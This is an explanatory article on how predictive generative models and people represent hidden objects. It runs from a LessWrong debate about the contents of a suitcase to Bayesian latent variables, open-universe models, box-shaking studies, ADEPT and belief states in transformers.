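# How predictive generative models represent objects they have not directly observed

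## What is the puzzle about the unseen contents of a suitcase?

A generative model is a mathematical model that assigns probabilities to possible observations, such as the next word of a text or the next frame of a video. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are generative models of text. Engineers produce them mainly by predictive training, in which they hide part of an input, have the model predict it, and adjust the model's internal settings to make the right answer slightly more probable. After a very large number of adjustments, the model predicts well. Some neuroscientists think the cortex, the outer layer of the human brain, learns from the senses in a broadly similar way.

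A predictive generative model receives only observations, but the causes of the next observation are often hidden. Suppose a film shows a traveller carrying a closed suitcase up the stairs of a hotel and opening it on the bed. No frame shows the contents until the suitcase opens, but a model will predict that frame better if it represents clothes as likely and bricks as unlikely, given how easily the traveller climbed the stairs. Statisticians use the term "latent variable" for a variable in a model whose value is not observed directly and has to be inferred from observations. "What is in the suitcase" can be a latent variable, with "a sock", "an apple" and "nothing" among its possible values.

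People, too, often think about objects they have not observed. Suppose a guest leaves a closed suitcase in the hall and the host wonders what is in it. It holds a sock, but for all the host knows, it could hold an apple. Nothing in the host's head resembles a sock more than it resembles an apple, yet the host seems to be thinking about that particular sock.

In philosophy, a representation is an internal state that carries content about something and can be accurate or inaccurate. A host who is convinced that the suitcase holds an apple has an inaccurate one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) defines reference as a relation between a representational item, such as a name, a picture or a mental state, and an object. The broadest term is intentionality, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* equates with aboutness, the feature by which thoughts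 and words pick things out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains that the word comes from the Latin *tendere*, and that the picture behind it is of the mind as a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. Beliefs, hopes and hatreds all have intentionality in this sense, and an intention to act is only one more example.

### The exchange between Byrnes and cubefox

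The suitcase example comes from an argument on the internet forum LessWrong. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on AI safety with a focus on the brain's algorithms, published *Intuitive self-models 2. Conscious Awareness* there on 25 September 2024. The post is part of a series on how people picture their own minds, and it treats "awareness" as a concept that the brain builds in the same way as any other. In the comments, a user called cubefox asked whether Byrnes meant to explain intentionality, the ability of minds to be about things. Ordinary physical objects apparently lack this ability, and how minds can have it is a central question in the philosophy of mind.

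Byrnes replied by describing how a learning algorithm builds a model. Light bounces off an object in the world, such as a machine, and reaches the eye, so the machine is one of the causes of sensory input. A learning algorithm learns to predict that input and builds up a model over time. Often, though not always, part of the model comes to resemble the machine structurally, meaning that the relations among the model's parts match the relations among things in the world. Byrnes later gave socks as an example. In the world, feet often have socks on them and socks are usually stretchy. In a person's model, the concept of feet is linked to the concept of socks, which is linked to the concept of stretchiness, and thousands of other facts have matching links. On this account, such a detailed match is astronomically unlikely to arise by chance. It arises because a model that matches the world predicts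 better, and the learning algorithm selects whatever predicts better.

In cubefox's example, someone thinks about the contents of a closed suitcase without knowing whether they are a sock, an apple or something else. Some part of that person's brain must stand for the contents, but that part does not resemble a sock, in structure or in any other respect, even if the suitcase does contain one. If the thought is still about the sock, resemblance cannot be what makes it so, even though a concept of a sock may resemble socks in some structural way.

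Philosophers distrusted resemblance long before this, for a different reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the difficulty to the medieval philosopher William of Ockham and gives two modern examples in which likeness fails to single out one object. In Ludwig Wittgenstein's example, a picture of a man walking up a hill looks just like a picture of a man walking backwards down it, but a thought about the climb is not also a thought about the descent. Nelson Goodman pointed out that an image of Mahatma Gandhi resembles everyone who looks like Gandhi, whereas a thought about Gandhi is not about his lookalikes. The suitcase raises a different objection, because the thought seems to be about its object even though the likeness is missing. Together, the two objections would mean that resemblance is neither sufficient nor necessary for aboutness. However, both were aimed at resemblance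 on its own, and Byrnes's case that a person's model of socks corresponds to socks had two further grounds. The model came from predictive learning from real socks, and it becomes active when real socks are in view and helps to predict what the person sees.

To the suitcase itself Byrnes gave a short answer: someone who does not know what is inside will of course have a model of the inside that corresponds rather little to the actual inside. For cubefox this conceded the point. People do succeed in thinking about things that they do not know in any direct way, and an account based on correspondence had left that success unexplained. The suitcase was only one item on a long list, which also included:

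- the person ringing at the door
- the cause of the car's failure to start
- a birthday present
- dinner a week ago, and dinner tomorrow
- the solution to an equation
- the unknown proof of a conjecture

The items are out of reach for different reasons, and the differences matter for Byrnes's picture, in which the thing in the world helps to cause the sensory input. The person at the door fits that picture easily, because that person rang the bell, and so does whatever is wrong with the car. The sock fits less well, because it adds a little to the weight of the suitcase but the host has not lifted the suitcase. Tomorrow's dinner has not been cooked yet, so it has not affected anyone's senses. The unknown proof would be an abstract object, which can't be seen, and it may not exist at all, since the conjecture may be false. An explanation of how people can think about all of these items therefore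 cannot assume that each one has affected the thinker's experience.

Byrnes did not accept that the list needed a special explanation. The host knows where the thing in the suitcase is, that it is smaller than a bulldozer, and that it is a tangible object, but does not know its colour or shape. Byrnes argued that such partial knowledge is normal, because "absolutely everything is like that". A person who looks straight at an object in good light still does not know its weight or what it is made of on the inside. On this view, thinking about the sock in the suitcase differs from thinking about a sock in plain view only in how much the thinker knows.

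In the second half of the reply, which concerned learning algorithms, Byrnes said that any generative model produced by predictive training will hold partial information of this sort in its latent variables and draw inferences from it. The model learns patterns from the cases it has encountered and applies them to a case it knows only partly. Having seen many suitcases opened, the host expects this one to contain soft clothes and would be surprised to hear it bark. Byrnes did not think this needed a theory to support it, because trained language models and the adult cortex already do it.

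In a brief reply, cubefox did not dispute any of this, but argued that although learning algorithms build such models, we still need a separate explanation of how representation and reference work, in a trained network or in a brain. The two then disagreed about whether such an explanation exists.

### Storage and reference

Part of the trouble is that the exchange contains two questions, and a person can fully answer one without addressing the other. The storage question is how a system holds and uses information about a thing it has not observed. The reference question is what makes that information about this thing and no other. Byrnes's reply about latent variables answers the storage question, but cubefox's complaint is about reference.

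The same difference had come up earlier in the thread, in an example about names. Yvain is an old pen name of the blogger Scott Alexander. If Scott is in the house, then Yvain is in the house, whether or not anyone knows that they are the same man. But if Steve is aware of Yvain, it does not follow that Steve is aware of Scott, because Steve may never have connected the two. This puzzled cubefox, who asked how there can be two different thoughts if thinking about someone is a relation between a thinker and a person, and there is only one person here. Byrnes saw no deep puzzle here. A reader who has not made the connection has one part of the model for Scott and another for Yvain, perhaps two different sets of neurons, and they can be active at different times. This fully accounts for what the reader's brain stores, and it explains why the reader may greet Scott at a party without mentioning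 Yvain's essays. But it does not explain why both sets of neurons concern the same man. As cubefox pointed out, Scott is not a part of anyone's model, so something has to connect the parts of the model to him.

A change to the host's story shows the same separation for an object that is out of sight. Suppose the guest's sister owns an identical suitcase. During the night she takes the guest's suitcase by mistake and leaves her own in the hall, with an apple in it. In the morning the host walks past and wonders again what is inside. Suppose also that an engineer has a complete record of the host's brain and can list every possibility it allows for, how probable each one is, and how each affects what the host expects to see, feel and hear. This list fully answers the storage question, but it fits both suitcases equally well and would be the same if the sister had stayed at home. One could say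 that the host's thought that morning is about the apple, because that suitcase is in front of the host, or about the sock now on the other side of town, because the host's beliefs came from the suitcase it is in. One could also deny that there is a definite answer. The engineer can't use the list to choose among these views, because it contains only what the host has stored.

An empty suitcase poses a serious problem for a theory of reference, though not for a generative model, which can treat "nothing" as one more value of the latent variable. Most relations require both of the things they relate to exist. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cleopatra cannot kiss Caesar unless Caesar exists, although a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never did. If thinking about the contents of a suitcase is a relation to those contents, then a host who wonders about an empty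 suitcase is related to nothing. In the thread, cubefox raised the same worry about the largest prime number, which does not exist either, even though thinking about it is different from thinking about God.

Philosophers usually put the reference question in terms of people. Weber (1998), in *Representation and Intention*, reports that Wittgenstein returned to it throughout his later work: "What makes my image of him into an image of him?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops it with the example of Ava, who believes that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a Socialist but has never seen him in person. Her belief is a state inside her, yet it also seems essential to the belief that it is about Jospin, who may be very far away. It is hard to see how something that goes on entirely within Ava can depend for its identity on a relation to someone else. The same puzzle arises for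 the sock, even though it is only a metre from the host.

A thing can also refer to something while carrying almost no information about it. In another example from cubefox, a local explains the way to a gas station, holding up the right fist for the station and the left fist for the next intersection. Apart from their positions, the fists carry no information about either place. According to cubefox, the right fist stands for the station because the local means it to, even if the listener misunderstands. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar account of words, signposts and paintings, which seem to get their aboutness from the minds of the people who make and use them. This explanation works for the fists because someone uses them to stand for places, but nobody uses the host's neurons to stand for the sock. So, as cubefox put it to Byrnes, it is not clear why a physical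 object like the cortex represents anything, if it does.

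## How can a model hold information about an object it has not observed?

A generative model can hold information about a hidden object by giving a probability to each thing the object might be. The latent variable, z, represents whatever is hidden, and x represents the observations. In the suitcase example, z is the contents and x is anything the host sees, hears or smells. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes a generative model as one that simulates how the real world generates the data, so it runs from causes to effects, such as from the contents of the suitcase to the noise it makes.

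The prior, p(z), is the probability of each possible content before any observation. The likelihood, p(x|z), is the probability of an observation if the content is z. Multiplying them gives the joint distribution, which is the probability that a certain content and a certain observation occur together:

p(x, z) = p(z) p(x|z)

The same noise can have several possible causes. To find how probable the noise is overall, one adds up the joint probabilities for every value of z. Statisticians call the result the marginal probability of x:

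p(x) = Σ p(z) p(x|z), summed over all values of z

Once the host has made an observation, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, which is the new probability of each content:

p(z|x) = p(z) p(x|z) / p(x)

The rule accounts for both how common each possible cause is and how well it explains the observation. The University of Minnesota's *Latent Variables*, a chapter in a perception textbook, gives the example of an unseen object that casts a person-shaped shadow on a wall. Piles of trash may be more common than people, but very few cast a shadow like that, so a person is still the better guess. If the object turns and its shadow becomes formless, a pile of trash becomes much more probable.

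### The suitcase in numbers

Suppose the host assigns a probability of 0.6 to the suitcase holding a sock, 0.3 to it holding an apple and 0.1 to it being empty. The host then tilts the suitcase and hears a thud. An apple would roll and cause a thud with probability 0.9, a sock would with probability 0.1, and an empty suitcase never would.

| Contents | Prior | Chance of a thud | Prior × chance | Posterior after a thud |
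|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sock | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Apple | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.33 | 1 |

The total of the fourth column, 0.33, is the marginal probability of a thud, and dividing each product by it gives the posterior. A sock was twice as probable as an apple before the thud, but an apple is now more than four times as probable as a sock, although the host has still not seen inside. Silence would also have been evidence. It would have raised the probability of a sock to 0.81 and of nothing being inside to 0.15, and lowered the probability of an apple to 0.04.

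The posterior also changes what the host should expect next. Suppose that opening the suitcase releases a smell of fruit with probability 0.8 if there is an apple inside, and never otherwise. To predict the smell, the model averages its probability over the possible contents, weighting each by how probable it currently is. This gives 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 before the thud and 0.8 × 0.82 = 0.65 after it. The thud affects the prediction only by changing the probability of an apple.

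A system could reach the same 0.65 without any variable for the contents, by keeping a table of how often a smell of fruit follows a thud. The table is small for two observations, but twenty yes-or-no observations have more than a million possible combinations, and the table needs an entry for each. A model with a variable for the contents needs 63 numbers, which are the three prior probabilities and the probability of each of the twenty observations given each of the three possible contents. This works as long as the contents account for any connection between the observations, as they do for the thud and the smell.

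Byrnes points out that partial knowledge is normal. For the thing in the suitcase, the model puts nearly all the probability for its location on one value but spreads the probability for its colour over many. For an apple on the kitchen table, the colour is settled too, but the weight is still a latent variable.

In realistic cases, the sum in Bayes' rule is hard to compute because it covers every combination of the latent variables. Thirty yes-or-no variables already have over a billion combinations. Kingma and Welling describe one way around this, the variational autoencoder, which trains two neural networks together. The generative model maps latent variables to observations. The recognition model maps an observation to an approximate posterior in a single pass, which avoids computing the full sum for each observation.

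### Variables for properties and variables for objects

The latent variable in the worked example describes the suitcase. It takes the value "sock" just as a variable for the suitcase's material might take the value "leather". Nothing in the model corresponds to the sock itself, so the model cannot represent two socks, or a sock and an apple together, unless someone adds those combinations to the list of values. It also cannot represent that the sock in the suitcase is the one missing from the laundry. If the guest puts the sock in a drawer, the contents of the suitcase change to "nothing" and the contents of the drawer change to "sock", but the model has no record that the same sock moved from one to the other.

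Alternatively, a model can have variables for an object, such as the kind, colour and location of object 1. When the guest unpacks, only the location changes, and the model keeps what the host has inferred about the colour. However, a modeller who lists the objects in advance must fix their number, and the host does not know whether the suitcase holds anything.

Russell (2015), in *Unifying Logic and Probability*, traces this difficulty to two assumptions behind many formal languages, including the database language SQL: that the only objects that exist are those the language has a term for, and that different terms always refer to different objects. Together they fix what exists before any evidence comes in. They suit a company's list of employees but not vision or the reading of text, because "real objects seldom wear unique identifiers" and a system has to work out from pixels or words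 which objects there are.

An open-universe probability model drops both assumptions. It assigns probabilities to possible worlds, which are data structures that each describe one complete way things could be. These worlds can differ in how many objects they contain and in which object each name refers to. In 2005 Brian Milch, Russell and colleagues published BLOG (Bayesian logic), a language for writing such models. A BLOG program describes a process that builds a world step by step (Milch and Russell, 2012, *General-Purpose MCMC Inference over Relational Structures*). Some statements add objects to the world, and others set the objects' properties and relations.

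A BLOG program for the suitcase could first choose the number of objects inside, possibly zero, and then a kind and a colour for each. The probability of any statement is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true. The probability that the suitcase holds something is therefore the total for all worlds with at least one object inside. The same rule applies to identity. In some worlds, "the thing in the suitcase" and "the sock missing from the laundry" refer to the same object, and the total probability of those worlds is the probability that the guest has packed the missing sock.

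The number of possible worlds grows very quickly. Russell gives a small example about burglar alarms and earthquakes, with at most three geological regions and at most four houses in each. It has 317,680,374 worlds with nonzero probability.

### Drawing balls from an urn

The standard small example of an open-universe model is an urn with an unknown number of balls. *Swift* (2016), a paper on running such models efficiently, uses an urn of between 1 and 20 balls, and the program predicts the colour of the next draw from the colours of earlier ones. A smaller urn is enough to show how a model can be used to infer whether two observations are of the same object. Suppose the urn is equally likely to hold one ball or two, and each ball is black or white with a probability of 0.5. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, and draws again, and both draws are black. The question is whether the same ball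 was drawn twice.

| What happened | Prior | Chance that both draws are black | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ball in the urn, drawn twice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Two balls in the urn, one of them drawn twice | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Two balls in the urn, each drawn once | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.4375 |

Before anyone looks at the colours, the probability that the same ball comes out twice is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. After two black draws, it is (0.25 + 0.125) / 0.4375, or 0.86. The matching colours are evidence that the same ball was drawn twice, because that requires only one ball to be black, whereas drawing two different balls requires both to be black. The probability that the urn contains only one ball also rises, from 0.5 to 0.57. Averaged over all the possibilities, the chance that a third draw is black is now 0.93. If one draw had been black and the other white, the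 urn would certainly contain two balls.

People make similar judgments outside the laboratory. Kemp, Jern and Xu (2009), in *Object discovery and identification*, ask the reader to imagine two photographs, one of Alice and one of Bob, each eating a sandwich next to a large statue. The statues look identical and so do the sandwiches, but most people will conclude that there is one statue and two sandwiches, because they have different prior knowledge about statues than about sandwiches.

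Kemp and colleagues tested whether people reason like an open-universe model by showing twelve adults a computer simulation in which a robotic arm drew a ball from an urn, held it under ultraviolet light to reveal a serial number, and put it back. In one condition the arm drew the same ball every time, and in another it drew a new ball every time. Before seeing each serial number, participants rated how likely the ball was to be the first one again and how likely it was to be one they had never seen.

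When the same ball kept coming out, participants became more confident that the next ball would be the same and judged that the urn held few balls. When every ball was new, they became more confident that the next would also be new and inferred that the urn held balls they had not yet seen. The model predicted both patterns. A rival model from research on categorisation did not, because it bases the chance of a new ball only on the number of draws so far, so it predicts the same chance in both conditions.

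In a further experiment, the same twelve participants could not identify all of the balls. Four white draws were all the same ball, while grey balls went back into the urn without anyone seeing their serial numbers. If there is one white ball and grey comes up as often as white, the urn probably holds about two balls, but if grey comes up three times as often, it probably holds more. Participants gave higher estimates in the second case, as the model predicted, though the model did not predict the exact number they favoured. The model did worse when participants had seen few serial numbers. In that case, it gave lower probabilities to larger numbers of balls, but most participants gave the same rating to every option from "exactly 1" to "more than 12".

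### One person under two names

The urn calculation also applies to Scott and Yvain. Suppose a reader knows some essays by each and starts with a probability of 0.01 that they are the same man. The reader then notices that both use a phrase that only one writer in 200 uses. If they are two men, the probability that both use it is 1/200 × 1/200. If they are one man, the probability is 1/200, because only one writer has to have the habit. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Scott is Yvain rises from 0.01 to 0.67.

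A reader who has never connected the names assigns most of the probability to worlds where they belong to two men, and in many of those worlds only Scott is in the house. When this reader hears that Scott has arrived, they have little reason to expect Yvain. The reader who noticed the odd phrase should think it at least 67% likely that Yvain is there after hearing the same news. An open-universe model therefore adds to Byrnes's account a way to represent how likely it is that both names belong to one man.

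Computer scientists call this problem identity uncertainty. It arises in search engines for academic papers, which have to group citations of the same publication even when scholars abbreviate or misspell them. Milch and Russell describe a system that Pasula and colleagues built for this in 2003. Its generative model first creates researchers and publications, then produces each citation by choosing a publication and imperfectly copying its title and authors. The system has to infer the publications from the citation text alone. There are far too many possible groupings to check them all, so it moves randomly between groupings by splitting or merging supposed publications, and spends more time on the more probable groupings. It recovered between 93% and 97% of the true groups exactly.

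In the exchange with cubefox, Byrnes imagined Google Maps showing two listings at one location, "KFC" and "Kentucky Fried Chicken". He explained that some function in the software checks whether a new entry is a duplicate, and that it missed this one. To learn why, one would read that function's code. Byrnes thought the case of Scott and Yvain should be explained the same way, with the brain in place of the software, and that it needs no theory of representation. He argued that defining "representation" precisely enough to cover the two listings would teach us nothing about the world and would not explain the mistake.

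For cubefox, the example was beside the point. A program can always check whether two of its own variables refer to the same location in memory, because it has full access to them. It has no such access to restaurants, so it can be wrong about whether two listings belong to one restaurant. According to cubefox, this explains why the function makes mistakes, but not what makes either listing represent the restaurant.

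The details of BLOG support cubefox here. In a BLOG model, a name refers to an object in a possible world, and a possible world is a data structure. Russell explains that the objects in it are numbered tokens with a type and a record of how the program generated them, such as the third house in the second region. A probability of 0.67 that Scott is Yvain is therefore the total probability of the data structures in which the two names refer to the same token. The calculation doesn't involve the man himself and would give the same result if a computer program had written both sets of essays as a hoax, so it leaves the reference question open.

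Byrnes can reply that engineers find and repair duplicate listings without settling that question. They do, but to call the missed duplicate a mistake, they have to assume that both listings are about one real restaurant. If "KFC" had been about a different branch, keeping the two apart would have been correct.

### Guessing what is in a box from its sound

Several groups have built models that infer the contents of a closed box, much as the host does with the suitcase. In *What's in the Box?*, Ying, Xu and colleagues (2025) filmed a person shaking two boxes with two to five household objects hidden in them. They gave 54 people the list of objects and asked how likely each one was to be in each box. They also built a model to answer the same question.

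The model first lists every way of distributing the objects between the boxes. For a yoga mat, a laptop and a pillow in two boxes, with neither box empty, there are six arrangements, which start with equal probability. A language model supplies each object's typical size and how much it varies, and a vision model estimates the size of the boxes. The program then samples sizes 1,000 times and counts how often the objects would fit. An audio model scores how well the sound of the shaking matches each object. The program combines both kinds of evidence into a posterior over the six arrangements. To get the probability that the laptop is in the left box, it adds up the probabilities of the arrangements that put it there.

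In this example the yoga mat was too long for the smaller box, so it had to be in the larger one. The box sizes didn't show where the laptop was, but the sound of a collision suggested that it was in the larger box. Over the 20 videos that Ying and colleagues kept for analysis, the model's answers correlated with people's at 0.78. A version that used only sound reached 0.55, and one that used only vision 0.52. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that is now several generations old, reached 0.31 when given the same videos.

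People were more confident than the model about some of the objects. Ying and colleagues suggest that people may have judged an object's weight from how the box moved, which the model ignores. The game is simpler than the suitcase example, because the players know which objects exist and only have to work out where they are. The model therefore needs variables for the objects' locations, but not for whether an object exists or how many there are.

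Wang, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *A Computational Model for Combinatorial Generalization in Physical Auditory Perception*, made fuller use of the generative direction, from causes to sounds. They simulated balls of polystyrene, wood, bronze or aluminium in a wooden box and trained a neural network to identify the material from the sound of a single ball. They then tested it on the sound of two or three balls together, which it had not been trained on. On its own, the network identified 73% of the materials with two balls and 67% with three.

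The combined model used the network's answer as a first guess. A physics simulator produced the sound that the guessed materials would make, and the program compared this with the sound it had received. The program then changed one material at a time and tended to keep changes that brought the two sounds closer. This raised accuracy to 90% with two balls and 82% with three. The same simulator had also produced the original sounds, which gave the model an advantage that a person with a real box lacks. The paper does not compare the model with people.

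Such a model has to work out what it would observe if the contents were different. *Children's exploratory play tracks the discriminability of hypotheses* (Siegel, Magid and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence that young children can do this. In one experiment, 16 children with an average age of four and a half wanted to find a shiny pencil. They learned that one box held either the shiny pencil or an ordinary pencil, and that another held either the shiny pencil or a small pillow. The experimenter had secretly put a shiny pencil in both, so the boxes made the same sound, but 81% of the children chose to open the box that might have held a pillow. A pillow would have sounded very different from a pencil, so the rattle was strong evidence that this box held the shiny pencil. It was only weak evidence that the other box did, because an ordinary pencil would have sounded much the same.

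In four further experiments, 96 children aged four to eight saw two tubes with different numbers of marbles. The experimenter emptied one tube into a box out of sight, and the children could shake the box for as long as they liked before guessing which tube the marbles came from. Siegel and colleagues measured how easy each pair of numbers was to tell apart with a standard formula from the study of perception, which divides the difference between the logarithms of the two numbers by a constant for the noise in hearing. By this measure, eight marbles are almost five times easier to tell from two than from six.

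The children shook the box for longer when the pair was harder to tell apart. Across 16 pairs, the correlation between average shaking time and the formula was 0.95. The number of marbles in the box made no detectable difference, so the children were not simply reacting to how the box sounded. They seem to have compared that sound with the one the other tube's marbles would have made, which they had never heard. Individual children varied much more than the averages, but in each of the four experiments at least 18 of the 24 spent more time on the harder pairs.

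### Keeping track of an object behind a screen

A host who has seen the guest put a sock in the suitcase only has to remember the sock after the lid closes, not guess what is inside. *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (Smith, Mei et al., 2019) presents a model of this ability called ADEPT. The model represents a variable number of objects, each with its own location and velocity, and updates their probabilities with every frame of a video.

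ADEPT starts with a neural network that picks out the objects in a frame and simplifies their shapes. Large thin panels become flat blocks, and everything else becomes an ellipsoid. The rest of the model works with a set of hypotheses, each a complete description of the scene, including anything out of sight. A physics simulator moves the objects in each hypothesis forward by one step. The program compares the result with the next frame, gives more weight to the hypotheses that fit, and drops many of those that do not. If a hypothesis places a ball behind a screen, the ball's absence from the frame does not count against it, so the ball stays in the model while it is hidden.

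The simulator also allows a small chance that an object will appear from nowhere, vanish, or abruptly change its velocity. This lets the model give an impossible event a very low probability and carry on from what it has just observed. Otherwise, such an event could leave the model with almost no hypotheses that fit. Smith and colleagues define surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observation, so an event with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.7 and one with a probability of 0.001 scores 6.9. Each video's score is that of its most surprising moment.

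The test used 1,512 videos in eight scenarios, most of them based on experiments with infants. In one scenario, an object goes behind a screen and is gone when the screen comes down. In another, an object passes through a solid wall. Each impossible video was matched with possible ones, and models were scored on how often they gave the impossible video the higher surprise score. Guessing would give 0.5. Smith and colleagues report an average of 0.79 for ADEPT, against 0.63, 0.57 and 0.47 for three neural networks that predicted the video without separate representations of objects. When the hidden object vanished, ADEPT scored 0.83 and the other three were all close to 0.5. One of the networks did better than ADEPT, 0.84 against 0.73, when a screen rotated through an object behind it and then came back to reveal the object.

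Sixty adults rated how surprising they found events in 64 selected videos, and ADEPT came close to human performance in six of the eight scenarios. One exception was the solid wall scenario, in which an object ended up just on the wrong side of the wall. Because the distance was small, ADEPT treated the mismatch as an error in perception and left the object where it had been, as if the wall were not there.

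The simplified shapes let ADEPT handle objects it has never encountered, but they lose information about identity. A toy truck and a toy rabbit of the same size and colour become much the same ellipsoid, so ADEPT could easily fail to detect a swap behind the screen. Smith and colleagues note that young infants are also insensitive to changes in an object's shape.

ADEPT's designers also built in the assumptions that a scene consists of objects and that those objects continue to exist behind a screen. ADEPT did not learn these assumptions from the 1,000 videos used to train the neural network that processes the frames.

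## Why would training to predict make a model represent hidden things?

Unlike ADEPT, language models and most video models start without built-in assumptions about objects. Even so, there is a general argument that good prediction requires information about hidden things. Since 2024, several groups have tested this argument by training networks on artificial data, so that the researchers knew exactly what was hidden.

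### Why different pasts need different internal states

Suppose two films both show a closed suitcase on a hotel bed for ten seconds. Earlier, the traveller packed a sock in one film and an apple in the other. During those ten seconds, the best prediction for the next frame is the same in both films, since it will almost certainly show the closed suitcase again. The best predictions differ once the traveller lifts the lid.

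Suppose a model reads a film one frame at a time and carries forward only its internal state, as a recurrent neural network does. If both films leave it in the same state, it will make the same prediction when the lid opens, and that prediction can't be the best one for both. To predict as well as possible, the model must be in different states for the two films throughout the ten seconds, even though the difference has no effect yet. More generally, if two histories give different probabilities to any future event, however distant, an optimal predictor of this kind must be in a different state after each.

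*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) takes this argument from computational mechanics, a theory of the limits of prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems. One of its examples is a source that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" can work out that the random digit comes next. An observer who sees "10" cannot tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. Both should give the next digit an even chance of being 0. If it is 0, the first observer can be certain that another 0 follows, and the second can be certain that a 1 follows. A model that treated "01" and "10" alike, because they give the same odds for the next digit, would be unable to predict the digit after that.

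The argument holds strictly for recurrent networks, but transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can access every earlier token (a word, part of a word or other symbol in the input). A transformer could therefore not represent the sock while the suitcase is closed and retrieve it from the earlier tokens when the lid opens. So Shai and colleagues tested the claim about transformers as a hypothesis.

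### A ball in one of two boxes

A hidden Markov model is a standard way to describe a process with hidden states. At each step, the process emits an observation and either changes state or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The belief state is the posterior distribution over the hidden states, given everything observed so far.

Suppose a ball is in either the left or the right box, and a sensor reports which. The sensor is right 80% of the time. Between readings, the ball changes box with probability 0.2. An observer who starts with no idea where the ball is and then gets two "left" readings should update as follows:

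| Step | Probability that the ball is in the left box |
|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 |
| First reading is "left" | 0.80 |
| The ball may change box | 0.68 |
| Second reading is "left" | 0.89 |
| The ball may change box | 0.74 |

Each reading updates the belief by Bayes' rule. The second "left", for example, gives 0.68 × 0.8 / (0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2) = 0.89. Each possible change then moves the belief closer to an even chance, because 80% of the probability for each box stays there and 20% moves to the other. This lowers 0.89 to 0.74, so the chance that the third reading is "left" is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.64.

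The general update rule does both steps at once. Let η be the row of probabilities for the hidden states, and let x be the new observation. For each possible observation there is a table T(x), whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process emits x and moves to state j if it is now in state i. The new belief state is

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator adds up the entries of the numerator. That sum is the probability that the observer gave to x beforehand. For a "left" reading, the row for the left box is (0.64, 0.16), because the sensor is right with probability 0.8 and the ball then stays with probability 0.8 or moves with probability 0.2. The row for the right box is (0.04, 0.16). Starting from (0.5, 0.5), the numerator is (0.34, 0.16) and the denominator is 0.5, which gives (0.68, 0.32), as in the table.

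An observer who keeps the belief state can discard the past readings, because they contain nothing else that helps predict later readings. A simpler summary, such as a count of "left" and "right" readings, loses information that helps with prediction. "Right" followed by "left" gives the left box a probability of 0.65, while the same readings in the opposite order give it 0.35. An optimal predictor of the sensor therefore has to carry information equivalent to a probability for where the ball is, even though it receives only readings.

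### Looking for belief states in trained networks

To test whether transformers do this, Shai and colleagues generated sequences from hidden Markov models and trained small transformers to predict the next token. They then fitted a probe, a simple regression, to read the belief states from the networks' activations, which are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input.

One process, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits three tokens. A belief state gives each hidden state a probability, and because the three probabilities add up to 1, it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller and smaller copies of itself. The network's last layer holds 64 numbers at each position in the input, and Shai and colleagues found a plane in this 64-dimensional space where the activations formed the same fractal.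 The pattern emerged gradually over training, and a probe fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states so that each was paired with the wrong input, the probe could do no better than map every input to the centre of the triangle.

A network that represented only its prediction of the next reading could also produce this result. In the two-box example, the chance of a "left" reading is always 0.2 plus 0.6 times the probability that the ball is on the left, so a regression can recover that probability from the prediction. Mess3 has the same weakness, but the other process that Shai and colleagues used does not. That process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 possible belief states, and many of them give the same prediction for the next token, so a probe could not distinguish them all from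 that prediction alone.

Here the distances between the network's internal states closely followed the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95). R² is the share of the variation that a fit accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit. Distances between next-token predictions accounted for much less (R² = 0.31), so the network represented distinctions that it did not yet need for predicting the next token. No single layer represented all of these distinctions, and the probe worked only on the activations of all the layers together. That fits the theory, because the last layer needs only the information that matters for the next token.

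The theory does not imply that a simple regression should be able to find belief states in a network's activations. Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that solves the three-bit task perfectly without storing belief states in a form that a simple regression can find. Trained networks do store them in that form, but this was a separate discovery. Shai and colleagues read the activations without changing them, so their experiments did not show that the networks use belief states to make predictions.

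### How a transformer computes a belief

The update rule processes readings in order because each belief depends on the previous one. Transformers instead use attention, which takes a weighted sum of information from all earlier tokens at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how small transformers trained on Mess3 deal with this difference.

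The network approximates an observer's belief in two stages. Attention starts from the belief the observer would have with no evidence and adds a separate correction for each past token, as if that token were the only one. The next part of the network, which processes each position separately, then adjusts the result to nearly match the correct belief.

The two-box example shows why the second stage is necessary. On its own, a current "left" reading raises the probability of the left box from 0.5 to 0.8, a correction of 0.3. A "left" reading from one step earlier raises it only to 0.68, a correction of 0.18, because the ball may have moved since. Adding both corrections to 0.5 gives 0.98, but the correct belief is 0.89. With three "left" readings, the sum is 1.09, which is impossible for a probability, and the correct belief is 0.92.

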